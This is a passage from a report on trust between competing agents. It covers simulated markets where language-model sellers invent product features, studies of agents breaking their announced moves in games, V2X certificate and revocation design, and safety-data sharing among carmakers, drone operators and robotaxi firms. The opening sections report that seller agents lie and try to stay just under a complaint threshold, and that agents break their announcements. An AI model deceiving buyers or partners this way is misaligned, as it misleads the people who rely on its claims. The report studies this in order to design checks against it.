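The penalty applies only when the complaint rate exceeds about 7.5 percent, because mistaken complaints alone could explain a rate up to that level. Honest sellers therefore kept all their sales, whereas under five other penalties they lost between 4 and 11 percent of them. Sellers that lied lost reputation and customers, which protected buyers even when the listings remained just as false.

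The reputation penalty alone barely changed what sellers wrote, and their claims mostly stayed false. Their behavior changed when the researchers added a short note after each fall in reputation, reminding the seller to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider what might have hurt them. The note didn't mention honesty. When it stayed in the seller's memory, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. When it didn't, sellers went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect.

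The note goes into the seller's own prompt, so a marketplace can add it only to selling agents it runs, not to those run by another operator. That operator might write a similar note itself if it lost enough sales, or it might tell its agent to lie more carefully. When the researchers told sellers to keep their complaints just below the threshold, the sellers misjudged it and lied far too much, which lowered their ratings. A program that calculated the threshold exactly would have avoided the penalty, but it could have misled only about 2 percent of buyers.

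### Free messages in repeated games

Deposits and penalties make false statements costly, but messages that carry no such cost can still affect behavior when the same agents meet repeatedly. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play four two-choice games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for ten rounds. In half the pairs, each agent sent one non-binding sentence before every round.

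With messages, agents switched their choice between rounds 18.9 percent of the time, down from 63.8 percent without them, and average payoffs rose. Play became steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and story. It became less steady in five, all of which framed the game as a social or team situation.

Two of the four models account for most of this. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B switched in more than 90 percent of rounds, often flipping back and forth for the whole game. Messages reduced their switching by 83 and 74 percentage points, respectively. For Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B, the reductions were 15 and 8 points. Some of the effect came from having any text in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the partner's message to Qwen with unrelated text, the expected switching still fell by 7 points, compared with 13 for the real message. All four models have between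 7 and 9 billion parameters, and larger models may not flip back and forth even without messages.

Steadier play makes agents easier to predict, but it doesn't mean they keep their word. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 do what they announce. In each of ten rounds, groups of five agents planned privately, announced what they would do, and then acted. How often they broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 96.7 percent of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but 15.3 percent of the time in one where the group's reward depended on the member who worked least. Claude never broke an announcement in that second game, but did so 61.9 percent of the time in another game, where an agent had to volunteer to take a loss for the group.

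Breaking an announcement wasn't always harmful. In the restaurant game, the group does best if everyone orders the cheap meal, but each diner gains by ordering the expensive one. Groups of Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, which left everyone better off. GPT-5.2 groups ordered expensive meals and earned a third less. A partner with a long record of either model's behavior could predict its orders quite well, whatever it announced, but a stranger could not.

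This matters most when agents from different developers meet. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments and others as non-binding. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An operator that tests its agent only against copies of itself would miss this problem.

### Stakes that exist only in the prompt

The agents in these markets owned nothing, and a seller's loss of its $8 deposit was only a line of text. A deployed language model would also learn about a penalty through text, so the lack of real money is a smaller limitation than the lack of operators. A firm that lost real deposits could rewrite its agent's instructions, switch to another model or leave the market, and a firm that profited from lying could train its agent to lie better. None of the simulations includes a firm that makes such changes over months.

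Some studies also script one side's reactions. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a simulated customer's trust is a number that starts at 0.85, 0.50 or 0.20 and drops by a fixed rule after a detected lie. This is a reasonable way to test how a service agent treats more and less trusting customers, but it can't show how a language-model customer would lose trust.

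Comparisons within one simulation are more reliable than the rates themselves. Misrepresented sales fell by two thirds when the only change was that sellers could offer a warrant, so the warrant is the likely cause. But the starting figure of 45.8 is a poor guide to real markets, since adding messages and bad news to the same simulation cut it to less than 10. The agents were also more alike than rivals would be, because GPT-4o played every buyer and seller in the warrant experiment and GPT-5.1 did so in the repair market.

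A simulation can also expose weaknesses that operators should look for in their own agents, such as ignoring a visible rating or spending too much on checks. Operators can follow this up without an artificial market because, as Chen points out, the logs of a deployed system already record which agents check which others. An operator could compare those checks with the errors it later discovers to see whether its agent is checking the right partners.

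## Systems in use: what a signed vehicle message proves

Unlike language-model agents, which decide case by case which claims to check, cars that exchange safety messages by radio check every message automatically. They use signatures and certificates that work between any two makes of car. The check is fast and hard to defeat, but it verifies only the sender's credentials.

### One message from car A to car B

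Suppose car A brakes hard just past a bend, where car B cannot see it. In North America, A's radio broadcasts a *basic safety message* up to ten times a second. At that maximum rate, a car traveling at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 meters between messages. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault et al., 2018) says each message contains the time and the car's position, speed and recent path. (V2X, or vehicle-to-everything, covers messages to other cars, roadside equipment and phones.) *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) also lists heading and brake status. European cars send an equivalent message, plus a separate type for sudden events such as a blocked road.

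A signs the message under IEEE 1609.2, the technical standard for securing this traffic. Its computer condenses the message and A's current certificate into a single short code, called a hash, and signs the hash with A's private key. If the hash didn't cover the certificate, someone who had obtained a different certificate for A's public key could copy a message A had signed, attach that certificate, and pass the message off as their own.

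B runs several checks before it uses the message:

- The signature must fit both the message and the certificate.
- A chain of signatures must connect the certificate to a root authority that B already trusts.
- The certificate must be valid this week and cover this type of message.
- The certificate must not match any entry on B's copy of the *revocation list*, which identifies devices that the authorities have withdrawn.
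- The time in the message must be recent, so a recording of yesterday's emergency stop fails.

B's maker sets it up with a list of root authorities to trust and the certificates of a group of *electors*. The electors can vote, by signing a ballot, to remove a compromised root authority and endorse a new one. Cars receive the result by radio or internet and accept it without a trip to a workshop. With five electors, the system can survive the loss of two.

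### Twenty names a week

To make tracking harder, A signs its messages with a changing set of *pseudonym certificates*, which contain no name, number plate or other real-world identifier. In the North American design, at least 20 are valid in any week, and A might switch every five minutes, which would let it drive for 100 minutes before reusing one.

An early American trial gave cars a new certificate for every five minutes, or 105,120 a year. Because the average US commuter drives less than an hour a day, more than 95 percent of them would have gone unused. A three-year supply would have been over 300,000 certificates, compared with 3,120 for a car that gets 20 a week.

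The smaller number has a drawback, because someone who gets control of the keys of a car with 20 certificates valid at once can pose as 20 cars. The certificate system itself therefore makes a small Sybil attack possible. B cannot tell whether two signed reports of the same hazard come from one car or two. The design depends on secure hardware in each car to protect the keys, and on authorities that can establish afterwards whether two certificates belong to the same car.

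### Why no single authority can track a car

A car joins the system through *enrolment*. In a secure setting, usually before the car is sold, an authority confirms that its radio is an approved type and issues an enrolment certificate, which Brecht and colleagues compare to a passport. The car never broadcasts this certificate and uses it only to request pseudonym certificates.

An organization that handled those requests alone would know every pseudonym A uses and could follow A by listening for them. The North American Security Credential Management System (SCMS) therefore divides the work among authorities run by separate organizations.

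| Authority | What it knows | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Which car is asking | The certificates it passes on, which are encrypted |
| Pseudonym certificate authority | What each certificate contains | Which car gets it, or which certificates go to the same car |
| Two linkage authorities | Half each of a code that ties a car's certificates together | The other half |
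| Location proxy | The car's network address | The encrypted request |

The registration authority also shuffles requests from many cars before passing them on. In the test version, it collected 10,000 requests or a day's worth, whichever came first.

A car would normally have to create thousands of keys and upload them all. Brecht and colleagues avoid this with a method they call *butterfly keys*. The car picks one secret number, k, and sends K = kG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve that everyone uses. It also sends a scrambling function, f. For certificate number i, the registration authority computes K + f(i)G. The pseudonym certificate authority then picks a random number, c, and adds cG, which gives the public key

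K + f(i)G + cG

It encrypts c and sends it to the car, and only the car can work out the matching private key, k + f(i) + c. The registration authority doesn't know c, so it can't recognize the finished key when A uses it on the road. The other authority doesn't know f, so it can't tell that two keys started from the same K. The certificates in current use build the key slightly differently, with the same effect. This scheme is secure only while nobody can calculate k from K, which a large enough quantum computer could do.

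### From a false message to a withdrawn car

Brecht and colleagues describe a car that reports its position 3 meters too far to the left, in the path of oncoming traffic. Oncoming cars raise collision alerts for a car that isn't in their lane. Each oncoming car saves the messages and sends them, with the certificates attached, in an encrypted report to a *misbehavior authority*. The registration authority also shuffles these reports so they do not reveal where the reporting cars have been.

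The reports may concern several of the offender's 20 certificates. To check whether two reported certificates belong to the same car, the misbehavior authority obtains the encrypted codes behind them and asks a linkage authority, which can answer with just yes or no.

If the misbehavior authority decides to withdraw the car, the registration authority stops issuing it new certificates. But the car may already have three years' worth in storage, and listing all 3,120 would make the revocation list enormous. The linkage codes reduce this to a single entry. Each linkage authority starts with a secret random number for the car, its *seed*, and hashes it once a week to get the next one:

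seed for week i = H(seed for week i − 1)

Each linkage authority derives 20 codes from each week's seed, one per certificate. The pseudonym certificate authority compares the two linkage authorities' codes bit by bit, writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, and puts the result in the certificate. For example, 1010 and 0110 give 1100. A linkage authority that knows only its own code, 1010, cannot work out the result.

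To withdraw the car, the misbehavior authority publishes both seeds for the current week. Every other car can then calculate the codes for this week and all later weeks, and reject any message that carries one. A hash is practically impossible to reverse, so the car's journeys in earlier weeks stay private. But if the car keeps transmitting, anyone who has the published seeds can link its messages from this week on.

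Each entry takes up about 40 bytes, and carmakers are expected to provide room for at least 10,000. The system is meant for 300 million vehicles, so if the authorities withdrew one in a thousand, the list would have 300,000 entries, 30 times as many as the smallest memories could hold. Brecht and colleagues suggest labeling entries by place or severity so that each car can keep the ones that matter most to it. Passing cars could also share the list with each other. In one simulation, a list sent from a single roadside unit spread across Zurich this way within a few hours.

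A few hours is fast for a revocation list, but a false message can do damage in under a second. In *Zero Trust-based Decentralized Identity Management System for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yousseef, Satam and colleagues (2025) argue that revocation lists are too slow and use too much bandwidth, and propose keeping credentials on a shared blockchain instead. In their simulations, this added less than 0.06 seconds of delay. The share of messages that got through fell by less than 7 percent in the city, but by 29 percent on a highway with 300 vehicles per kilometer. Losing that many safety messages in dense, fast traffic is a serious drawback, even if credentials can be withdrawn sooner.

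### How Europe withdraws a car

European cars also have a long-term enrolment credential and short-lived certificates for signing. ISO/TC 204's *ITS cybersecurity controls* treats the European "authorization ticket" as the equivalent of the North American pseudonym certificate. The idea of having several certificates valid at once came from the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, a European industry group.

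The European system differs mainly in how it handles withdrawal. It generally relies on refusing a withdrawn car new tickets and letting the old ones run out, rather than publishing linked codes for it. Brecht and colleagues considered this approach for North America but thought that cars there could not connect often enough to collect certificates in small batches.

Refusing to issue new tickets is simpler than publishing a list of withdrawn cars, and better for privacy in one respect. Cars have no long list to download, and nobody publishes a code that makes a withdrawn car's journeys linkable. But other cars will keep accepting signatures from a car that sends false messages until its stored tickets expire, which could be three months if it has three months' worth. With the North American list, they could reject its signatures as soon as they receive the list. Europe also divides the work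 more simply, between one authority for enrolment and another for tickets, so the two could identify a car by pooling their records. In the North American system, more organizations must cooperate to withdraw a car.

### What B knows when every check passes

B knows that this message was signed a moment ago with the key of an approved device, that nobody has altered it since, and that B's copy of the revocation list does not include that device. *Interoperable Connectivity* (Chang, Hatcher and colleagues, 2024), a supplement to the US national deployment plan, calls this "ecosystem trust" and describes stronger versions. A certificate can also show that the device passed a performance test, such as one of how accurately it locates itself, or that it has permission to use a service, such as turning traffic lights green for an ambulance. The same checks work over other channels, such as satellite,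 which Wyoming's transport department uses to send signed road warnings.

None of this shows that the message is true. Medam notes that a compromised car with valid credentials can keep sending plausible false data "indefinitely", though this assumes that nobody reports the car and revokes its credentials. A performance test makes honest errors less likely, but it cannot detect changes the owner makes to the car afterward.

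B also doesn't know whose car A is. Pseudonym certificates hide both the owner and the operator, so if A lies, operator Y cannot record the lie against operator X. Only the authorities can link a car's behavior over time, and their main sanction is to remove the car from the system entirely. Brecht and colleagues provide *identification certificates*, which give up anonymity for purposes such as letting a vehicle onto a closed road. A robotaxi company that wanted its everyday messages to carry an operator-level name would need something similar.

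### Cars, roadside units and radio rules

Going by the figures carmakers have published, Europe has the most cars with this equipment. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* reported in October 2025 that the company had built more than two million cars with its version, Car2X, for the European market. Two months later, *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, gave the figure as 2.3 million. Fewer cars than that are transmitting, because the main user has to switch Car2X on and some of the cars will have left the road.

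Germany's motorway company has fitted radios to over 1,000 roadworks trailers, and Austria has roadside units throughout its motorway network. Volkswagen also mentions large numbers in Italy, Spain, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovenia. Trailers are a sensible place to start because, if 1 percent of cars have the radio, a trailer can warn one passing car in a hundred, while only about one in 10,000 encounters between two cars involves two radios.

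American deployment consists mainly of local projects. A $60 million federal program is paying for sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah that are meant to be national models. The Arizona grant covers 750 physical and virtual roadside units and about 400 vehicles, according to RCR Wireless News' *DoT releases national V2X plan*. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* reports that Texas and Utah demonstrated their systems in July and August 2026, as they had to do to receive money for the next phase, and that Arizona is due to follow later in the year. One target in a draft of the national plan now looks optimistic. It was to equip a quarter of the junctions that have traffic lights in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2026, as Electronic Design reported.

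The US does not require cars to have these radios. The Department of Transportation proposed requiring them in new light vehicles in January 2017 but withdrew the proposal in 2023. European law does not require them either. Volkswagen sells Car2X as an option on eight models and fits it as standard on one.

The US regulator, the FCC, has changed its rules for vehicle radios more than once. It now reserves 30 MHz of spectrum near 5.9 GHz for transport, less than half of the original band, and requires cellular V2X. Its November 2024 order set power and bandwidth limits for that technology. Roadside units that use the older Wi-Fi-based technology, DSRC, have until December 14, 2026 to shut down. Volkswagen's European cars use a radio of that older type. The two types of radio can carry the same messages and signatures, but they cannot communicate with each other.

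China is settling on 5.9 GHz, along with the US, the EU and India, according to Telecompaper's *Qualcomm to add Japanese V2X frequency to Snapdragon auto chips*. Japan uses 760 MHz. A shared band makes it cheaper to build one chip for several markets, but cars are still incompatible if they use different radio technologies or do not recognize each other's certificate authorities.

### How far reporting and withdrawal have got

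Methods for signing messages are much more developed than methods for revoking a vehicle's credentials. In 2018, Brecht and colleagues had a complete procedure for revoking a car's credentials, but no final format for misbehavior reports, and other researchers were still developing the methods for judging those reports. In 2024, Chang and colleagues described the criteria for identifying and reporting problem devices, and the process for revoking their credentials, as "an active work area". A training course from the U.S. Department of Transportation lists deciding which devices' credentials to revoke among the main practical challenges, along with enrolling devices and keeping them supplied with certificates.

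Part of the difficulty is that several companies sell certificates, and cars from different makers can trust each other only if those companies accept common rules. *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), from 5GAA, an association of car and telecommunications companies, found no common certificate policy in the US or Canada. Some providers had written their own, which 5GAA considered incomplete. One provider's practice statement (AUTOCRYPT, 2026) includes procedures for authenticating requests to revoke a vehicle's certificates. Such procedures are necessary, but they do not settle how much evidence should be enough to revoke the certificates of another company's customer.

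Revoking a car by mistake would cause that customer serious trouble, because a car on the North American revocation list can return only by repeating the whole enrolment process. An authority therefore has good reason to act slowly, and until it revokes a car that sends false messages, that car keeps passing every check.

### Should a driverless car rely on these messages?

Public bodies and suppliers expect connected cars to prevent many crashes. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* calls V2X "critical" to eliminating road deaths, and its 2024 national plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, calls it "a powerful tool" for the same purpose. Volkswagen's head of driver assistance, Veronica Lehr, says it can make traffic "more cooperative and anticipatory".

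The best argument for this view is that radio works where sensors don't. During the Texas demonstration, it rained so hard that drivers could barely make out the traffic lights, but the system still gave them the signal status and warned them of people on the road. Radio likewise alerted B to car A behind the bend, where no camera on B could have seen it.

The crash figures are less convincing. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS) Retrospective Analysis and Looking Into the Future* (2026) credits Wyoming's roadside alerts with a 42 percent fall in average annual crashes. But weather and traffic also change from year to year, and Chang and colleagues note that the pandemic disrupted the federal pilot projects, including Wyoming's. Without a comparison with similar roads, it is hard to say how much of the fall the alerts caused.

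CARIAD advertises "45.000 fewer crashes" in a headline. That is roughly the total number of rear-end collisions with injuries in Germany in 2024, according to eeNews Europe's *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*. Simulations suggest that early warnings and partial braking could mitigate a large share of these crashes, but the headline would be right only if the technology prevented all of them.

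Private businesses interviewed for the Department of Transportation's 2026 report said that automated vehicles "are being designed to operate on existing roadway infrastructure". Only five of the 24 organizations interviewed were private businesses, and only one of those was a carmaker, so this is thin evidence about the industry. But there is a strong reason to design the vehicles this way. The EU has roughly 250 million cars, so even if all of Volkswagen's 2.3 million were transmitting, a driverless car would get messages from about one car in a hundred. It would have to detect the other 99, and every pedestrian, with its own sensors. Once it can do that, a message is useful mainly when there is something its sensors can't see.

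The two sides are closer than they seem, because a car can use messages without depending on them. The risk depends on what a message is allowed to make the car do. The risk assessment behind the North American design found that a hacked certificate system posed no direct risk to life, but it assumed that messages would only produce warnings for a human driver. Volkswagen's optional Travel Assist already goes beyond warnings and can slow the car for a traffic jam that is still out of sight. Medam warns that a filter strict enough to stop every false braking alert would also block some real ones.

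A cautious design could let a signed message make the car slow down gently or check its surroundings more carefully, but never make it speed up or cross a junction it cannot see into. A false message would then delay B, as in the blocked-road example, but B would brake hard only for something its own sensors had confirmed. This gives up part of the benefit, since B would also brake less sharply for the real car behind the bend. American work on combining connectivity and automation is still at an early stage. In the summer of 2026, the Department of Transportation was offering up to $5 million for prototypes that use both in a carmaker's own vehicle.

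## Systems in use: what competing operators share with one another

Certificates let cars from rival manufacturers check each other's messages, but they give no company a reason to send any. If operator X warns operator Y about ice on a bridge, Y's customers have a safer trip, although X paid for the sensors that found the ice. X benefits only if Y sends warnings in return. Sharing other data could do X more harm, because pick-up records show where its customers are, test routes show which districts it plans to enter, and failure reports show what its software can't yet handle.

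### When rivals gain by pooling what they know

Suppose X and Y run robotaxis in the same city, and only X can forecast tomorrow's demand. Whether X should share the forecast depends on how the two compete, as Xavier Vives showed in *Duopoly information equilibrium* (1984).

Suppose each company decides how many cars to send out, and the fare is then D minus the total number of cars. D is equally likely to be 12 (a quiet day) or 24 (a busy one), and running a car costs nothing. If X keeps its forecast of D to itself, Y always sends out 6 cars, while X sends out 3 on quiet days and 9 on busy ones. X earns 9 or 81, an average of 45. If X shares the forecast, both companies send out 4 cars on quiet days and 8 on busy ones. X's average falls to 40, and Y's rises from 36 to 40. Sharing hurts X because it leads Y to send out more cars on busy days, when X earns most.

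Suppose instead that they compete on fares, and each sells D minus twice its own fare plus the other's fare in rides. If X keeps the forecast to itself, Y always charges 6, while X charges 4.50 on quiet days and 7.50 on busy ones and earns 76.5 on average. If X shares it, both charge 4 on quiet days and 8 on busy ones, and each earns 80 on average. X earns more by sharing because Y also raises its fare on busy days, so X can charge more without losing as many riders.

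X therefore does better to share its forecast if it and its rival compete on fares, and to withhold it if they compete on fleet size. Both examples assume that X decides whether to share before it sees the forecast, and reports honestly if it shares. The answers are reversed for information about X's own costs. A rival that learns X's costs are low will send out fewer cars if they compete on fleet size, which helps X, and will cut its fares if they compete on fares, which hurts X.

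Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, explain that the results of Vives and of another economist, Gal-Or, on uncertain demand are special cases of a more general model. They also separate one-sided disclosure from an exchange in which a firm that withholds its data gets nothing. An exchange can benefit firms that would never disclose anything unprompted. When *n* firms compete on quantity and face the same uncertain demand, pooling everything they know is profitable if

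(effect of a rival's output on a firm's price) / (effect of its own output) < 2/(n + 1)

The limit on how similar their services can be is two thirds for two firms and one third for five, so a large group has to be more varied than a small one. Companies with distinct services may therefore pool their forecasts, but companies that sell nearly identical rides won't.

A report of ice on a bridge contains almost no information about demand or costs, so under these models X has little reason to hide it. X could still keep its warnings to itself as a selling point, especially if its fleet is large, because a large fleet gains less from pooling. Suppose ten connected cars cross the icy bridge before one of X's customers does, and each reports the ice to its own maker. If X made 10 percent of connected cars, pooling would raise its customer's chance of a warning from 65 to 100 percent. If X made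 half of them, the chance would already be 99.9 percent without pooling. On a quiet road that only two cars have used, the chances without pooling would be 19 and 75 percent, so even the large maker would benefit from sharing.

### Europe's exchange of hazard data

Carmakers, map firms and road authorities in Europe pool hazard reports through Data for Road Safety (DFRS), which grew out of a meeting of transport ministers in February 2017. The BMW Group lists the early members as BMW, Ford, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo Cars, map firms HERE and TomTom, and public bodies from five countries. After a pilot, members signed a five-year agreement in 2020. DFRS had more than 30 partners by February 2026, according to *DFRS strengthens EU Vision Zero efforts with MDS cooperation* (2026) by ERTICO, the transport partnership that chairs the exchange.

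*ERTICO-ITS Europe activities relevant to Mobility Data Infrastructure* (Csepinszky, 2025) sets out the three main rules of a road-safety data exchange. Members exchange data free of charge, anyone who receives something must contribute something, and members may use the data only to create safety warnings. The warnings cover eight kinds of hazard defined in EU law, such as slippery roads, obstacles, unprotected accident sites and wrong-way drivers. Members don't have to contribute equal amounts. For example, a carmaker can supply data while a map firm supplies the service that turns it into warnings.

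*Analysis of options for the creation of safety-related traffic information* (Margalith, Sickenberger and Wohak, 2022) describes how data from carmakers passes through other companies or authorities before it becomes a traffic warning. A carmaker usually supplies processed signals, such as a breakdown call or the activation of anti-lock brakes, and keeps the raw sensor recordings. Another company or authority puts the signals from different makers into a common form. A third combines them, so that several traction-control signals and a low temperature become "slippery road due to ice". The signals normally still show which maker they came from, but the finished warning doesn't, so a driver of a rival brand learns about the ice without learning whose cars detected it. The firms that handle the signals could learn more than the driver does, and only the contract stops them from using that information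 for other purposes.

ERTICO reports 4.7 million events in one month of 2025. BMW alone supplies data from about 8 million cars, so even if every event came from a BMW, those cars would have averaged less than one each that month. A car with a safety radio can send a message every tenth of a second. Sharing so little data keeps the exchange's costs low and reveals little about any fleet.

Even so, carmakers were slow to connect. Margalith and colleagues had planned to assess the quality of the pilot's data for the German government in 2020. Only one carmaker had connected to the server they were using when they started, so they compared ways of organizing the exchange instead, though more carmakers connected during the project. Fleet.ie's *Data for Road Safety moves from ‘Proof of Concept’ to long-term deployment* reports that the pilot eventually handled tens of millions of messages and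 that cars could produce data for five of the eight hazard types. But *Enhancing road safety by extending the vehicle's horizon* (2024), from the Dutch research institute TNO, still described the trust needed for shared road data as "currently lacking".

Safety ratings now give carmakers another reason to take part. Euro NCAP, the organization that awards new cars their safety stars in Europe, signed an agreement with DFRS in May 2025. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) only awards points for hazard sharing, up to 3 of the 40 for driver assistance, although Euro NCAP (2025) had called it a "pre-requisite for the safety rating". A car must be able to both send and receive warnings to qualify, so a maker can't earn points by using other makers' data without supplying any. Reports entered by drivers don't count as sending.

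In interviews with the trade publication Intertraffic, Euro NCAP's technical director, Richard Schram, added that the feature must be standard on the model and free of subscription charges. He also pointed out that nearly all new cars had automatic emergency braking within a few years of Euro NCAP adding it to the ratings in 2014. Mohanad Ismail, who heads the exchange's technical group, described a surge of inquiries before the new rules took effect, including some from carmakers outside Europe. This suggests that the points matter to carmakers, though those who inquire may not go on to share data.

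The rating rewards participation more than accuracy. For each type of hazard, the maker declares on a form that its cars exchange data with DFRS. Schram says that makers "cannot rule out any information" in the exchange. This prevents a large maker from accepting data only from chosen partners. Taken literally, it would also prevent a maker from ignoring a partner that keeps sending false reports. A sensible reading would let makers wait for a second report before warning a driver. Csepinszky's conclusions in November 2025 still included the need to agree on measures of data quality and find a business model to sustain the exchange.

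There is little evidence of how the exchange affects safety. Ismail told Intertraffic that some members had responded to accidents faster, and that reports of slippery roads matched weather data well. The match makes the reports more credible, but they are most useful where the weather data shows no hazard, such as at a single frozen bend. ERTICO's *Data for Road Safety publishes its first Impact Report* says the exchange is "already making European roads safer", but gives no figures.

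### Delivery drones that share flight plans

Drone operators need each other's data more urgently than carmakers do, because a collision between their drones would destroy both aircraft and could injure someone below. In 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorized two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas without a pilot keeping every drone in sight. The companies share their planned routes and keep their drones apart themselves, under FAA oversight.

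The method follows a technical standard, ASTM F3548-21, according to DRONELIFE, a news site for the industry. No company holds all the flight plans. Before each flight, the operator's software, or that of a service provider it has hired, goes through four steps:

1. It describes the flight as one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time.
2. It asks a shared index who else has plans in the area. The index lists whose each plan is, roughly where and when it applies, and a code for its latest version, but not the plan itself.
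3. It requests those plans directly from the other operators. Two plans conflict if their blocks overlap in both space and time.
4. If there is a conflict, it changes the route or the departure time. If not, it adds its own plan to the index and submits the version codes of all the plans it has read.

The index rejects a new entry if any of the codes is missing or out of date. This prevents two operators from reserving the same block at the same moment. The operator that tries to register second no longer has a complete set of codes, so it has to read the first operator's plan and check again.

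Each operator reveals where a drone will be and when, but not the customer's name, the parcel or the price. A rival that kept asking about the whole city could still work out which neighborhoods order most. FAA slides include a service that would let the agency look up service providers' past data, which could help it notice such behavior. An operator might also reserve more airspace than it needs and leave its rivals with longer routes. This exaggeration shows only when the plan is compared with the drone's actual track.

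Operators trust the plans partly because of testing. According to Dallas Innovates' *Drone History Made in North Texas with First FAA-Approved Commercial Flights*, Wing and Zipline first used the system while flying in separate airspace. The FAA let them share airspace only after thousands of safe flights. UAS Vision's *FAA Makes Drone History in Dallas Area* quotes an FAA manager who said the agency had required "exhaustive research and testing". The open-source project InterUSS also provides automatic tests that submit invented flights to an operator's software and check that it rejects conflicting ones. During a real flight, the software must notify the other operators if a drone leaves its reserved block.

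Wing and another delivery company, Flytrex, later became the first in the US to use this kind of coordination in daily deliveries over the same neighborhoods. Flytrex counted 17 service providers and operators in the wider FAA program in January 2026. By June, according to Unmanned Airspace, the two companies reported thousands of automatically coordinated flights a month and no airspace conflicts.

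That is a good record, but the companies reported it themselves, and it covers less than a year. If they had made 30,000 flights without a conflict, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. The companies also didn't say how many plans the software had to change, so it isn't clear how many conflicts the exchange prevented. The index contains only participants' plans, so it can't warn a drone about a crane or a hobbyist's aircraft.

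### What driverless-car companies disclose

Driverless-car companies have disclosed more to researchers and regulators than to each other. Since 2019, Waymo has published sensor recordings under a license that allows only non-commercial use, so researchers can study them but a rival can't build its product on them. Waymo also publishes its crash rates, and in both cases it chooses what to release.

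US law requires companies to share a minimum of crash information. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the country's road safety regulator, requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes to the agency. It covers driverless cars and cars with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed together. The latest version took effect in June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, the order no longer requires a report on a driver-assistance car solely because it was towed. Companies must still report a crash if an airbag inflated, someone was taken to hospital or a pedestrian was struck.

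Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* lists three parts of a crash report that companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. Other operators could learn the most from these parts. Without the version, they can't tell whether the reporting company has already fixed the fault, and without the description, they can't check whether their own cars would have made the same mistake. The reporting company can fairly argue that sharing these details would help competitors catch up, but it could also prevent another crash.

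The reports also give the number of crashes without the miles driven. By crash count alone, a company with 40 crashes in 20 million miles looks four times worse than one with 10 crashes in 1 million miles, even though it has 2 crashes per million miles and the other has 10.

The reports are credible mainly because lying to the regulator is an offense and other people may have seen the crash. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise's reports to the regulator left out the dragging, which belonged in the description of the crash. The regulator fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024, and Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. When a company keeps the description of a crash confidential, the regulator can still read it, but witnesses can't compare it with what they saw.

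### Where safety data ends and market signals begin

In the fare example, X and Y both earned more once they shared a forecast, without agreeing on a price. Currarini and Feri note that such results matter to competition authorities, which have to decide whether an exchange of information is evidence of collusion. Sharing can make price-fixing easier, because each firm can see whether the other is keeping its fares high, but profitable sharing doesn't prove that firms are fixing prices.

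US and European authorities have acted against information exchanges between competitors. In 1992, the US Justice Department sued eight airlines, alleging that they negotiated fare increases by posting future fares in a shared database, then changing or withdrawing them. The airlines settled. Also in 1992, the European Commission prohibited an exchange among tractor makers in the UK that contained no prices but let each maker follow its rivals' sales in detail.

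Labeling information as safety data isn't enough to justify sharing it with competitors. A warning about ice on a bridge helps any driver without revealing a company's plans. A notice that operator X will have 40 cars at the airport at six might help prevent a traffic jam, but it would also reveal to a rival, Y, how much capacity it will face. A reasonable test is whether the receiver needs a detail to avoid the danger. Y needs to know that a lane is blocked, but not which company's car is blocking it or how many other cars that company has nearby. A drone operator needs a rival's flight plan for the next few minutes, but not its schedule for next month.

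DFRS stays well on the safe side of this line, because its members may use the data only for warnings and the finished warnings leave out the carmaker. Drone plans are closer to it, because they are recent, detailed and tied to a named operator. Several months of plans would show where a company is growing. Limits on who may request a plan and how long they may keep it would reduce that risk without making flights less safe. An agreement between members can't remove the legal risk, and Csepinszky notes that the DFRS contract leaves its members' existing rights and obligations unchanged.

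### What the three cases have in common

| | Hazard warnings | Drone flight plans | Crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the data | Carmakers, map firms, road authorities | Operators flying nearby | The regulator, and the public in part |
| Why companies supply it | Reciprocity, rating points | Avoiding collisions, permission to fly | Legal duty |
| Main check | Contract, self-declaration | Tests before approval, tracking in flight | Penalties, witnesses |
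| Reported record | 4.7 million events in a month | Thousands of flights a month, no conflicts | At least one serious omission |

In all three cases, an outside body has leverage over the companies. Euro NCAP awards points, the FAA grants permission to fly, and the road safety regulator can impose penalties. Shared interests were enough to start the hazard exchange, but the rush of inquiries came only when the ratings changed. More cars also had internet connections by then, so the new ratings may not fully explain the rush.

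The two exchanges between companies also share small, short-lived facts. An ice warning is worthless to a competitor by the next day, but companies hold back most on detailed crash records, which can be useful for years. The checks are strictest where an error would do the most damage. A false hazard warning usually reaches a human driver who can look at the road, but if a flight plan is missing, a drone's software acts without a human check.

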